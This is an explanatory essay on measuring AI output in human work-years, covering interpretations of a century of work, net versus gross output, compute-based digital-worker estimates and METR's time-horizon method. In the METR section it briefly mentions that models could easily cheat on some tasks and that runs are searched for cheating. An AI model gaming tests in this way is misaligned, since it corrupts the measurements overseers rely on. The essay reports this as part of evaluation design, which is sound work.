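# Measuring AI output in human work-years, and whether it grows exponentially

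## What "a century of human work in a year" can mean

One way to measure the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as software, documents and proofs, is to estimate how many hours people would have needed to produce it. People use this measure to claim that AI does, or soon will do, a century of human work in a year. A century of work is 100 work-years, and a work-year is one person's full-time work for a year. At 2,000 hours per work-year (eight hours a day, five days a week, fifty weeks), a century of work is 200,000 hours.

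Whether the claim holds depends on how we convert AI output into human work-years, and whether it will hold soon depends on whether that output grows exponentially. The phrase itself is also ambiguous, because "a century" can mean an amount of labour, the length of one project, or a period in a field's history. These differ so much in difficulty that one version could already be true while another never comes true.

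### Labour, projects and progress

Any firm with a hundred full-time employees does a century of work in a year, so as an amount of labour it is modest. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that turns forecasts of AI labour into headcounts, puts one day's work by all of Google DeepMind at a year and a half. The post assumes that people work 2,000 hours a year, but its figures are consistent only with a work-year of 8,760 hours, which is every hour in a calendar year. With 2,000-hour work-years, DeepMind's day comes to about 6.6 years, so its staff would do a century of work in roughly fifteen days. The post's main example is 1.8 million years of work done in 2.4 months, which it says would take around 40 million people, but with 2,000-hour years it would take nine million.

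AI can already work at the required pace on a single well-chosen job. *Forget six fingers. AI's bigger story is quantity*, a November 2026 opinion column in The Business Times, describes how AI rewrote a programming tool of half a million lines in a new language in 11 days. The tool's creator estimated that the job would have taken three expert engineers a year. Three work-years every 11 days comes to 99.5 work-years over a full year. This calculation relies on the creator's estimate, assumes there are some thirty more tools worth porting, and leaves out the hours of whoever steered the rewrite, but it shows that a century a year is a low threshold. In *AI Changed Work Forever* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson forecasts that by 2050 most people will command fleets of "digital workers" (running instances of AI that stand in for full-time staff) larger than today's biggest multinationals,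 which would make a century of work a year negligible.

It is much harder to finish one project that would have taken a person, or a team of fixed size, a hundred years. The pieces of such a project depend on each other, so a bad early decision can spoil decades of later work, and adding more workers may not help. *2026*, by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, comes closest to this meaning. It predicts that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) will do a day's work very soon "and a century’s worth of work eventually", reaching century-long tasks by 2037.

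The date comes from extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In the essay, the horizon is about 30 minutes at the beginning of 2026 and doubles every seven months. Going from half an hour to 200,000 hours takes 18.6 doublings, or just under eleven years, so the date follows if the trend continues. But the extrapolation only estimates how large a task an agent could complete, not how long the agent would take or how many such tasks it would finish in a year.

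One of the essay's own examples, "200,000 clinical trials no one’s cross-referenced", is closer to plain labour. At an hour per trial, it is a century of work that a hundred people could mostly divide among themselves and finish in a year. Refactoring the entire US tax code for coherence, another of its examples, is more like a real century-long project, because each change affects the others. The AI work demonstrated so far falls well short of that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports AIs completing single, easy-to-check software tasks that would take humans months to years, and a one-year task is a hundredth of a century's work.

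A century of a field's progress is a different quantity, because it counts results. The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI will give "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of biology's progress. These are mostly tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and he thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

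He is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Cells and animals grow at their own speed, laboratories take time to build, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has produced results.

Amodei's assumptions show that the years of labour AI performs can far exceed the years of progress it produces. He imagines millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the bottom of that range, one million copies running day and night at ten times human speed would perform about 44 million work-years of labour each year, or 438,000 centuries. He expects this to produce roughly ten years of progress in biology per calendar year. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how much labour AI performs from his forecast of progress alone.

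In January 2026, Amodei extended his forecast from biology to scientific and economic progress, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* that Dan Schulman, the chief executive of Verizon, told a Ford event that "the collapse of the 21st century" would come within five to ten years. He seems to be echoing Amodei's phrase "compressed 21st century". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses the narrower question of whether AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic, which would mean two years' progress in one.

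Headlines conflate these versions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) leads with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge developed with Anthropic's model Claude in about six weeks. The 167 years before the proof measure how long the problem stayed open, not how much human work it required. For much of that time nobody may have been working on it, and at other times many people were working in parallel, while also building theory that later proofs use. To convert the proof into labour, someone would have to estimate how long a capable mathematician would have needed, and there is very little evidence for such an estimate when no human had solved the problem.

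### Gross and net output

For labour, at least, the accounting is simple to write down. Human-equivalent hours are the hours a skilled person would have needed, without AI, to produce what an AI system produced. Gross output adds these up over all the tasks whose results somebody accepted, and net output takes off the hours people spent getting there:

net output = (sum of human time over accepted tasks) − (human hours for instruction, checking and repair)

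Suppose an AI system attempts 40 tasks that would each take a person five hours, and its users accept 30 of them. Gross output is 150 hours. If people spent 20 hours writing instructions, 35 hours checking all 40 results and 15 hours on repairs, net output is 80 hours. The ten rejected tasks add nothing to gross output, but people still had to check them. With only 12 acceptances and the same human effort, gross output would be 60 hours and net output minus 10, so people would have spent less time doing those 12 tasks themselves.

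The formula does not include the machine's running time. The newsletter One Useful Thing cites a test in which a model worked alone for 14 hours on a software package that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That counts as 80 to 680 gross hours, and it would count the same if the run had lasted a month. Running time matters only because it limits how many such jobs fit into a year.

The volume of output doesn't measure work either. Alpöge's first release of the Riemann proof, in a computer-checkable formal language, was roughly 17 million lines of code, and VentureBeat reports that others have since rewritten it in about 76,000. Measured by line count, the first version would be over 200 times as much work, even though both prove the same theorem.

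The figure therefore depends heavily on what "accepted" means. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses a strict standard. It tests AI systems on tasks from its author's own job and asks when they will do them well enough that he would "personally use their outputs in practice". Looser standards, such as passing an automatic test, accept more output but leave some of the work to later repairs, where it is easy to miss.

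Checking may turn out to be the largest cost. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, believes that a small group of users now get years of expert work done in weeks while most professionals see only a modest uplift. He also worries that people cannot review what thousands of agents produce together. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a forum post, gives the corresponding ceiling, known as Amdahl's law: if a fifth of the work has to stay human, the largest possible gain is fivefold, and if a tenth stays, tenfold. Under the tenfold ceiling a century of finished work would still keep ten people busy for a year, however fast the AI was. (The subtraction also treats all hours alike. If a senior engineer spends an hour checking what a junior would have written in two, the formula records a gain of one hour,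 though in wages it may be close to nothing.)

### Whose hours, and who would have paid for them

"The hours a skilled person would have needed" doesn't specify which person. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses the time a human expert takes (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Many of the workers it timed were contractors. They earned extra for speed or success, which ordinary employees mostly don't, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the person unusually explicitly, as a skilled research engineer inside an AI company "who doesn’t have that much context on the specific task".

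That last qualification can change the answer a lot. Suppose a large program has a fault that its maintainer would fix in 20 minutes, while an equally good engineer who had never seen the code would need three hours. If an AI system fixes it, the gross output differs ninefold depending on whose time is counted. The maintainer's time is the right one for a firm deciding whether to give the AI the maintainer's own work, and the newcomer's time is right for a firm that would otherwise have hired somebody.

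An average worker's time is a poor measure of difficult tasks, because most people would never finish a research-level proof and the human time would be infinite. Using experts' time keeps the figure finite, but the total then mixes experts' hours with clerks' hours.

Another problem is work that nobody would have paid a human to do. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes how its author had an AI system do the research and charts for an article, which he says would have taken him hours. Since he didn't have to do the work, he had the AI make many versions and picked some. The acceptance rule excludes the versions he discarded but still counts the ones he kept and would never have commissioned at human prices.

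Mechanical power is an older case of the same conversion. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, puts a labourer's muscle power at about 100 watts and American energy use at roughly 10 kilowatts per head, the equivalent of 100 servants working night and day for every person in the country. The physics is sound, but nobody had to choose between electricity and a hundred servants, and a good part of the energy goes into things like disposable food containers, which no one would have hired a servant to make. Crawford expects people to "waste" cheap intelligence in the same way.

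Human-equivalent hours measure what it would have cost to get the work from people. If a buyer accepts the work at the AI's price but would have refused it at the human price, its value to that buyer lies between the two prices, which can be very far apart. Human-equivalent hours can therefore greatly overstate the work's value, while national accounts can understate it. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, point out that gross domestic product covers only what people buy and sell, so an AI system that improves a free service, or makes an office run better at no extra charge, may add little to it. AI could do a century of human-equivalent work by the formula above and barely raise an economy's measured output.

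### What exponential growth means

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. One Useful Thing explains that on an exponential "each change over a fixed window is larger than the one before it". The changes also get larger in the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, but it is not exponential because the ratio between successive terms falls. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. If it lengthens, growth is slower, even though the curve may look just as steep on an ordinary chart.

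A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2 to the power 365/d each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for time horizons since 2019, or growth of 3.6 times a year. METR also rounds this to "7 months", but a doubling time of exactly seven months would give 3.3 times a year, and after ten years the resulting totals differ by a factor of 2.8. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, puts the more recent pace at about 10 times a year, a doubling time of 110 days.

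| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.9 years |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| 110 days | 10 times | 2.0 years |

A century of work is a hundred times one work-year, so the last column shows how long it would take to get from one to the other if the trend continues. Exponential growth also puts most of the gain at the end. One Useful Thing counts eight doublings in METR's measure, from four-minute tasks to tasks of about 17 hours. The last doubling added 512 minutes, slightly more than the 508 added by the previous seven combined.

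Longer tasks are only one way for output to grow. Gross output is the number of runs, times the share of runs that people accept, times the human time each accepted run is worth. Three times as many runs, each worth twice the human time, give six times the gross output if the acceptance rate stays constant. If the acceptance rate halves because longer tasks fail more often, gross output only triples. The product of two growing exponentials grows faster than either, so if the number of runs doubles every twelve months and the human time per accepted run doubles every six, gross output doubles every four months at a constant acceptance rate.

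Net output can grow faster or slower than gross output. In the example with 40 tasks, tripling the number of runs and doubling their length raises gross output sixfold, from 150 to 900 hours. If human effort triples along with the number of runs, from 70 to 210 hours, net output rises more than eightfold, from 80 to 690 hours. If longer results are so much harder to check that human effort rises ninefold, to 630 hours, net output reaches only 270 hours. People must also have those hours available, and The Business Times notes that human attention does not improve exponentially.

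## Estimates from computing capacity

One way to estimate AI labour ignores the work and counts the machinery. Language models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and a company's chips can produce only so many of them in a day. Dividing that total by the number of tokens that match one person's working day gives a number of digital workers:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

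In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, made this estimate for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. It arrived at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Readers can redo most of the steps by hand, which shows why the interval is so wide.

### How many tokens OpenAI produces

Epoch estimated the token supply in two ways, from hardware and from usage. For the hardware estimate, it put OpenAI's total stock of AI chips at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. About 44% of this stock, or around 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users, while the rest trained new models or ran experiments.

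An H100 has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 480,000 of them at full speed would do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Real systems run much slower, and Epoch assumed that OpenAI's chips reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. At 12%, the daily total is 10^25 operations, the figure Epoch used.

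Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token it generates. Each parameter requires two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by that range gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

The usage estimate starts from ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in June 2025, which Epoch extrapolated to around 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch added another 25% for the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, and got 20 trillion. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

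This is hard to check against published figures because companies tend to count tokens differently. At its developer conference that autumn, OpenAI (2025) advertised 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, or 8.6 trillion a day, about twice what Epoch had allowed for. But OpenAI didn't say whether this includes input tokens (the text customers send), which usually far outnumber output tokens.

Epoch's own comparison has the same problem. It judged 19 trillion plausible because Google's models were processing around 35 trillion tokens a day (closer to 33 trillion, based on the monthly total of 980 trillion). A later article, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, treats Google's totals as very likely including input. At that article's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, Google's models were writing under 4 trillion tokens a day. Google's figure therefore gives little support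 to the 19 trillion estimate for OpenAI, though the estimate could still be right.

### How many tokens match a working day

Epoch first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. That is 182,000 words in eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers. This assumes that one token of GPT-5's output is worth one token of human thought, which Epoch doubts. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought, but it needs many more than a human on other work.

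The other divisor comes from METR's timed software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this range gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

Epoch's figure of 7 million combines the two estimates. The midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale is 7.5 million, so the combined figure seems to depend far more on how many tokens one model needed for METR's software tasks than on the speed of thought. The same ratio should not be expected to hold for contract law or bookkeeping.

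### Brains and chip-hours

Before there were AI models to measure, the usual method was to compare computers with brains. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10^19 a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would run about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That factor doesn't follow from the published figures and is probably a mistake, since 7 million is about 70 times 100,000, and the 80 million from thinking speed is 800 times.

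The two methods also assume different working hours, with the simulated brains running around the clock and a digital worker working eight hours a day. Converting the brain estimate to eight-hour days raises it to nearly 350,000 workers and narrows the gap to a factor of about 20.

Some gap remains because the brain method counts all the computation a brain is presumed to do, regardless of how much a task requires. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 operations to do eight hours of METR's tasks, while a brain would use 3 × 10^19 in eight hours. The token method is better here because it starts from tasks that a model did. The number of operations a brain performs is also very hard to establish, as Epoch acknowledges.

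A third method converts chip-hours into hours of human labour. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. Nvidia's installed stock at the end of 2024 was about 4 million H100-equivalents, so if every chip ran models, they would do 8 million hours of work per hour. That is about 1% of what the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers would do if they all worked for that hour.

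Milkweed's estimate that an hour of human labour takes half an hour of H100 time is too low. Milkweed reads METR's results as $80 of API use for 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 an hour, and takes this to be half the hourly cost of an H100. That implies a chip price of about $12 an hour. Epoch AI puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024, and at those prices $6 buys two to three chip-hours. If half the API price is the seller's margin, which is Epoch's guess for OpenAI's models, an hour of labour takes one to one and a half chip-hours. Across these cases, Milkweed's figure of 8 million is too high by a factor of two to six.

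A second error has the opposite effect. Chips can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while a person works about 2,000, so each round-the-clock worker in Milkweed's count does the work of more than four people. With both corrections, the result is 0.6% to 1.7% of the world's knowledge workers, so the conclusion of about 1% holds up, mostly because the two errors happen to offset each other.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates only 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch's median for OpenAI alone. The two estimates assume similar output per worker. An 01.me worker generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, and Epoch's median implies 2.7 million a day (19 trillion divided by 7 million). The difference must therefore come mainly from how many tokens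 each estimate assumes the chips can supply. The 01.me definition also counts an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of a person's work, regardless of how much the agent gets done.

### Which inputs matter most

The best-measured input in Epoch's estimate is also the one that matters least:

| Input | Epoch's range | High end ÷ low end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's total stock of chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
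| Share of paper speed that chips reach | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens that match a working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

The second and third rows affect only the hardware estimate. The usage figures limit how much these rows can change the total, but nothing similar limits the last row. The same chips give an estimate of 80 million workers with the thinking-speed divisor, compared with 2.4 million at the far end of METR's range.

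Counting input tokens can change the result just as much. Milkweed cites research-engineering tests in which agents used an average of 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run. If the supply figure includes input tokens but the divisor does not, the estimated number of workers could be nearly 60 times too high.

Output also depends on the length of the text being processed. To produce each new token, a model has to read its parameters and a stored record of the
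conversation so far. With long texts, chips spend most of their time moving this data, so their rated speed is a poor guide to their output. Epoch AI modelled the output of Nvidia's two newest chip types at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply, if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It adjusted the calculation to fit 111 benchmark runs on real hardware. It estimated up to 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests (8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out), but as little as 500 million when each request has 128,000 tokens of input.

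That is a 40-fold difference from the same chips, and digital workers would be towards the slow end. Agents that write software send about 25,000 tokens in an average request, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. At 500 million tokens a second, the chips would produce 43 trillion a day, enough for 5 to 54 million workers by METR's range. Epoch's 2025 estimate for OpenAI didn't model memory limits directly, so its figure of 7 million is probably too high for long jobs.

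### Figures for 2026

A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch derived this from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, using the power each chip type draws and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, which is close enough that the estimate looks reliable.

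About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models for users, which makes 870,000 chips. Holding everything else in the October estimate fixed, simple arithmetic gives:

7 million × 870,000 ÷ 480,000 ≈ 12.7 million digital workers

Epoch has not published this number. The estimate assumes that models still take as much computing power to run as GPT-5 and still need as many tokens per hour of human work, and neither is likely to be true by late 2026. Uncertainty about chips alone would give a range of 9 to 16 million. Using the thinking-speed divisor would give 145 million, and using METR's range would give 4 to 44 million.

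The five largest AI developers had a combined 6.1 million or so H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total above 15 million. These five therefore had around two fifths of the total, which is consistent with the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If all five ran models on half their chips, the same arithmetic would give about 45 million digital workers.

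But they don't all use half. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free users took up to another 7%. The rest includes training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which the filing doesn't separate. That internal use is surely AI labour too. Companies can also move chips between these uses, so the number of AI workers a company could deploy depends partly on how much research it would give up.

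Google has the best recent series of token counts. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* puts usage across Google's products at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or 107 trillion a day. Dividing that by METR's range of tokens per worker per day would give 13 to 133 million digital workers. Assuming eight input tokens for every output token, about 12 trillion of the daily tokens are output, enough for 1.5 to 15 million workers. Many of those tokens go into summaries of search results, which nobody would have hired a person to write.

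### How fast capacity is growing

OpenAI's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It grew 17-fold in two years, doubling about every six months. The yearly growth factors (3.7 and 4.5) are consistent with exponential growth, though three points are not much to fit a curve to. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, doubling in just under seven months.

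Google's API token volume has grown at a similar rate. Pichai (2026) reported 22 billion tokens a minute in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) put the figure at 32 billion by October, four times the level of a year before.

Growth in Google's total across all products has slowed, however. Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month and growth of more than 20 times in a year. The earlier figure of 980 trillion, from mid-2025, was more than double the total for that May, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. The May 2025 total was therefore below 490 trillion, and it grew at least 6.5 times to reach 3.2 quadrillion a year later. That is still very fast, but if the yearly factor has dropped from above 20 to about 7, growth has been slower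 than exponential.

Growth will probably slow further unless running the models gets much cheaper. Epoch estimates from proxies that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times the growth rate of supply. Pichai describes Google as "supply constrained", and Anthropic reports the same in its filing. Companies can keep increasing their token counts with limited chips by moving everyday users to smaller models, which use less computation per token.

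The number of digital workers might not grow steadily even if the number of chips did. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, which reuses Epoch's figure of 7 million, describes factors that could raise or lower the number. Each year, available computing power grows two- to fourfold, and the number of models of a fixed ability that a chip can run often grows more than tenfold. Larger models, or models that have to process images and video, would reduce the number of digital workers. The article's forecast is that the number will "increase somewhat".

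### Potential and delivered work

All of these estimates far exceed a century of work in a year, which 69 digital workers would supply by working eight hours every day. At Epoch's median of 7 million digital workers, those 69 correspond to about five of OpenAI's 480,000 chips. All 7 million would do a century of work about every five minutes, and the 400,000 at the bottom of the interval would do nearly 6,000 centuries of work a year.

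These figures estimate potential labour, and only on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI states that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, since most jobs include tasks the models can't do at any price. Similarly, the 80,000 Hours article says that computing power would support the output of millions of engineers if the models could do a mid-level engineer's work. People tend to omit this condition when they quote the number.

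The chips were also already in use. Epoch's estimate of what OpenAI's hardware could produce overlaps with its estimate of what ChatGPT and the API were producing, at around 20 trillion tokens a day. To run the equivalent of 7 million workers, OpenAI would have had to take chips away from the people sending those 4 billion messages. Some of the messages were for work, but many were presumably recipes, homework and small talk, and the token count includes them all.

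The calculation also ignores rejected results and human effort. If users reject half the results, the tokens behind each accepted result double and the number of effective workers halves. If each digital worker's day also requires just 15 minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking, seven million digital workers would need about 219,000 people doing this full-time. OpenAI's customers may well have that many people, but estimates based on chips can't show whether those people spend their time this way or what they get for it.

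A token count is weak evidence of how much work AI has done. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. By METR's range, that would be equivalent to between 10,000 and 96,000 extra full-time staff. But agents could use the same number of tokens whether they finished a great deal of work or made no progress, and a model that needed twice as many tokens for the same job would double the estimate of extra staff.

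Still, even a tiny share of this capacity would be enough to produce a large output. At Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI's models would deliver a century of gross output in a year if one part in 100,000 of their capacity produced work that somebody accepted. At the bottom of the interval, the required share would be one part in 5,800. It would be surprising if usage on this scale fell short of that, but only records of finished tasks can show whether the output exceeds the hours people put into getting it.

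## Timed tasks: how the time horizon is measured

The most important figure in the capacity estimates, the number of tokens equivalent to an hour of human work, comes from METR's timed tasks. METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, times the people, and counts how often the AI succeeds. It then calculates each model's time horizon from these results. METR published the method in March 2025 in a paper by Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, and in January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1.

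### Tasks and testers

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with eight hours allotted to each. METR wrote the remaining 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, so that it could also measure old models that fail at anything longer.

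One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to have value as standalone projects at around an hour.

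Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

The human times in the original paper come from over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens. METR's own staff did the very short tasks in a web app that timed them precisely.

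Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. METR ignores the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying all n of them together and taking the nth root. If three testers finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better. In a note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa writes that using the ordinary average would make the measured task lengths about 25% longer (METR, 2026).

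RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, and each task's pass mark is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The original suite had 21 such tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the larger suite, or about 66, rely on an expert's estimate. Many of these are among the longest tasks. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most task lengths in the range that matters most for current models are estimates.

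### From runs to a horizon

An AI system attempts each task several times (eight in the original paper, six now). In each attempt, a program called a scaffold lets the model run commands and read the results until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Software then marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR also searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers check whatever the search flags.

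METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. If p is the chance of success and h is the human time for the task, the curve is:

logit(p) = a − b·ln(h)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A higher a means a more capable model, and a higher b means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR chooses the a and b that make the observed results most likely. It also groups similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as four.

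At a 50% success rate the odds are even and the logit is zero. At 80% the odds are four to one and the logit is ln 4, or 1.386. Solving for h gives the two horizons:

50% horizon = e^(a/b)

80% horizon = e^((a − 1.386)/b) = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/b)

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With h in minutes, b is therefore 0.585 and a is 3.31. On this curve, the model's chance of success is 71% for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour task.

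To find the margin of error, METR repeats the calculation on random samples of its tasks and runs. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes doesn't mean that the model works for that long. The horizon also doesn't measure the amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

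Opus 4.5 would have to complete about 41,500 tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes each to do a century of work, which would take 83,000 attempts at a 50% success rate. We can't tell from the horizon whether anyone has that many suitable tasks, or how many hours people would spend finding the failures.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks were in the first third could hand them over with little checking, but anyone else would have to check everything.

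### Why 80% horizons are so much shorter

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on b. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built a very simple model from this idea. It assumes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

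p = 0.5^(h / 50% horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so it can't necessarily do the longer task just by carrying on.

In Ord's model the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. That was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's comparison, whose horizons of 15 and 59 minutes gave a ratio of 0.25. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 0.09. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. With the same 50% horizon, the two curves give Opus 4.5 these success rates:

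| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

One reason METR's curve is flatter is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Ord points out that if some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential. The model already fails many of the hard tasks at short lengths, and as tasks get longer, its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. A model averages 80% only when tasks are short enough that it passes most of the hard ones too.

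The other reason is the shape of the curve, which approaches 100% success on trivial tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, which closed roughly half the gap to Ord's 0.32.

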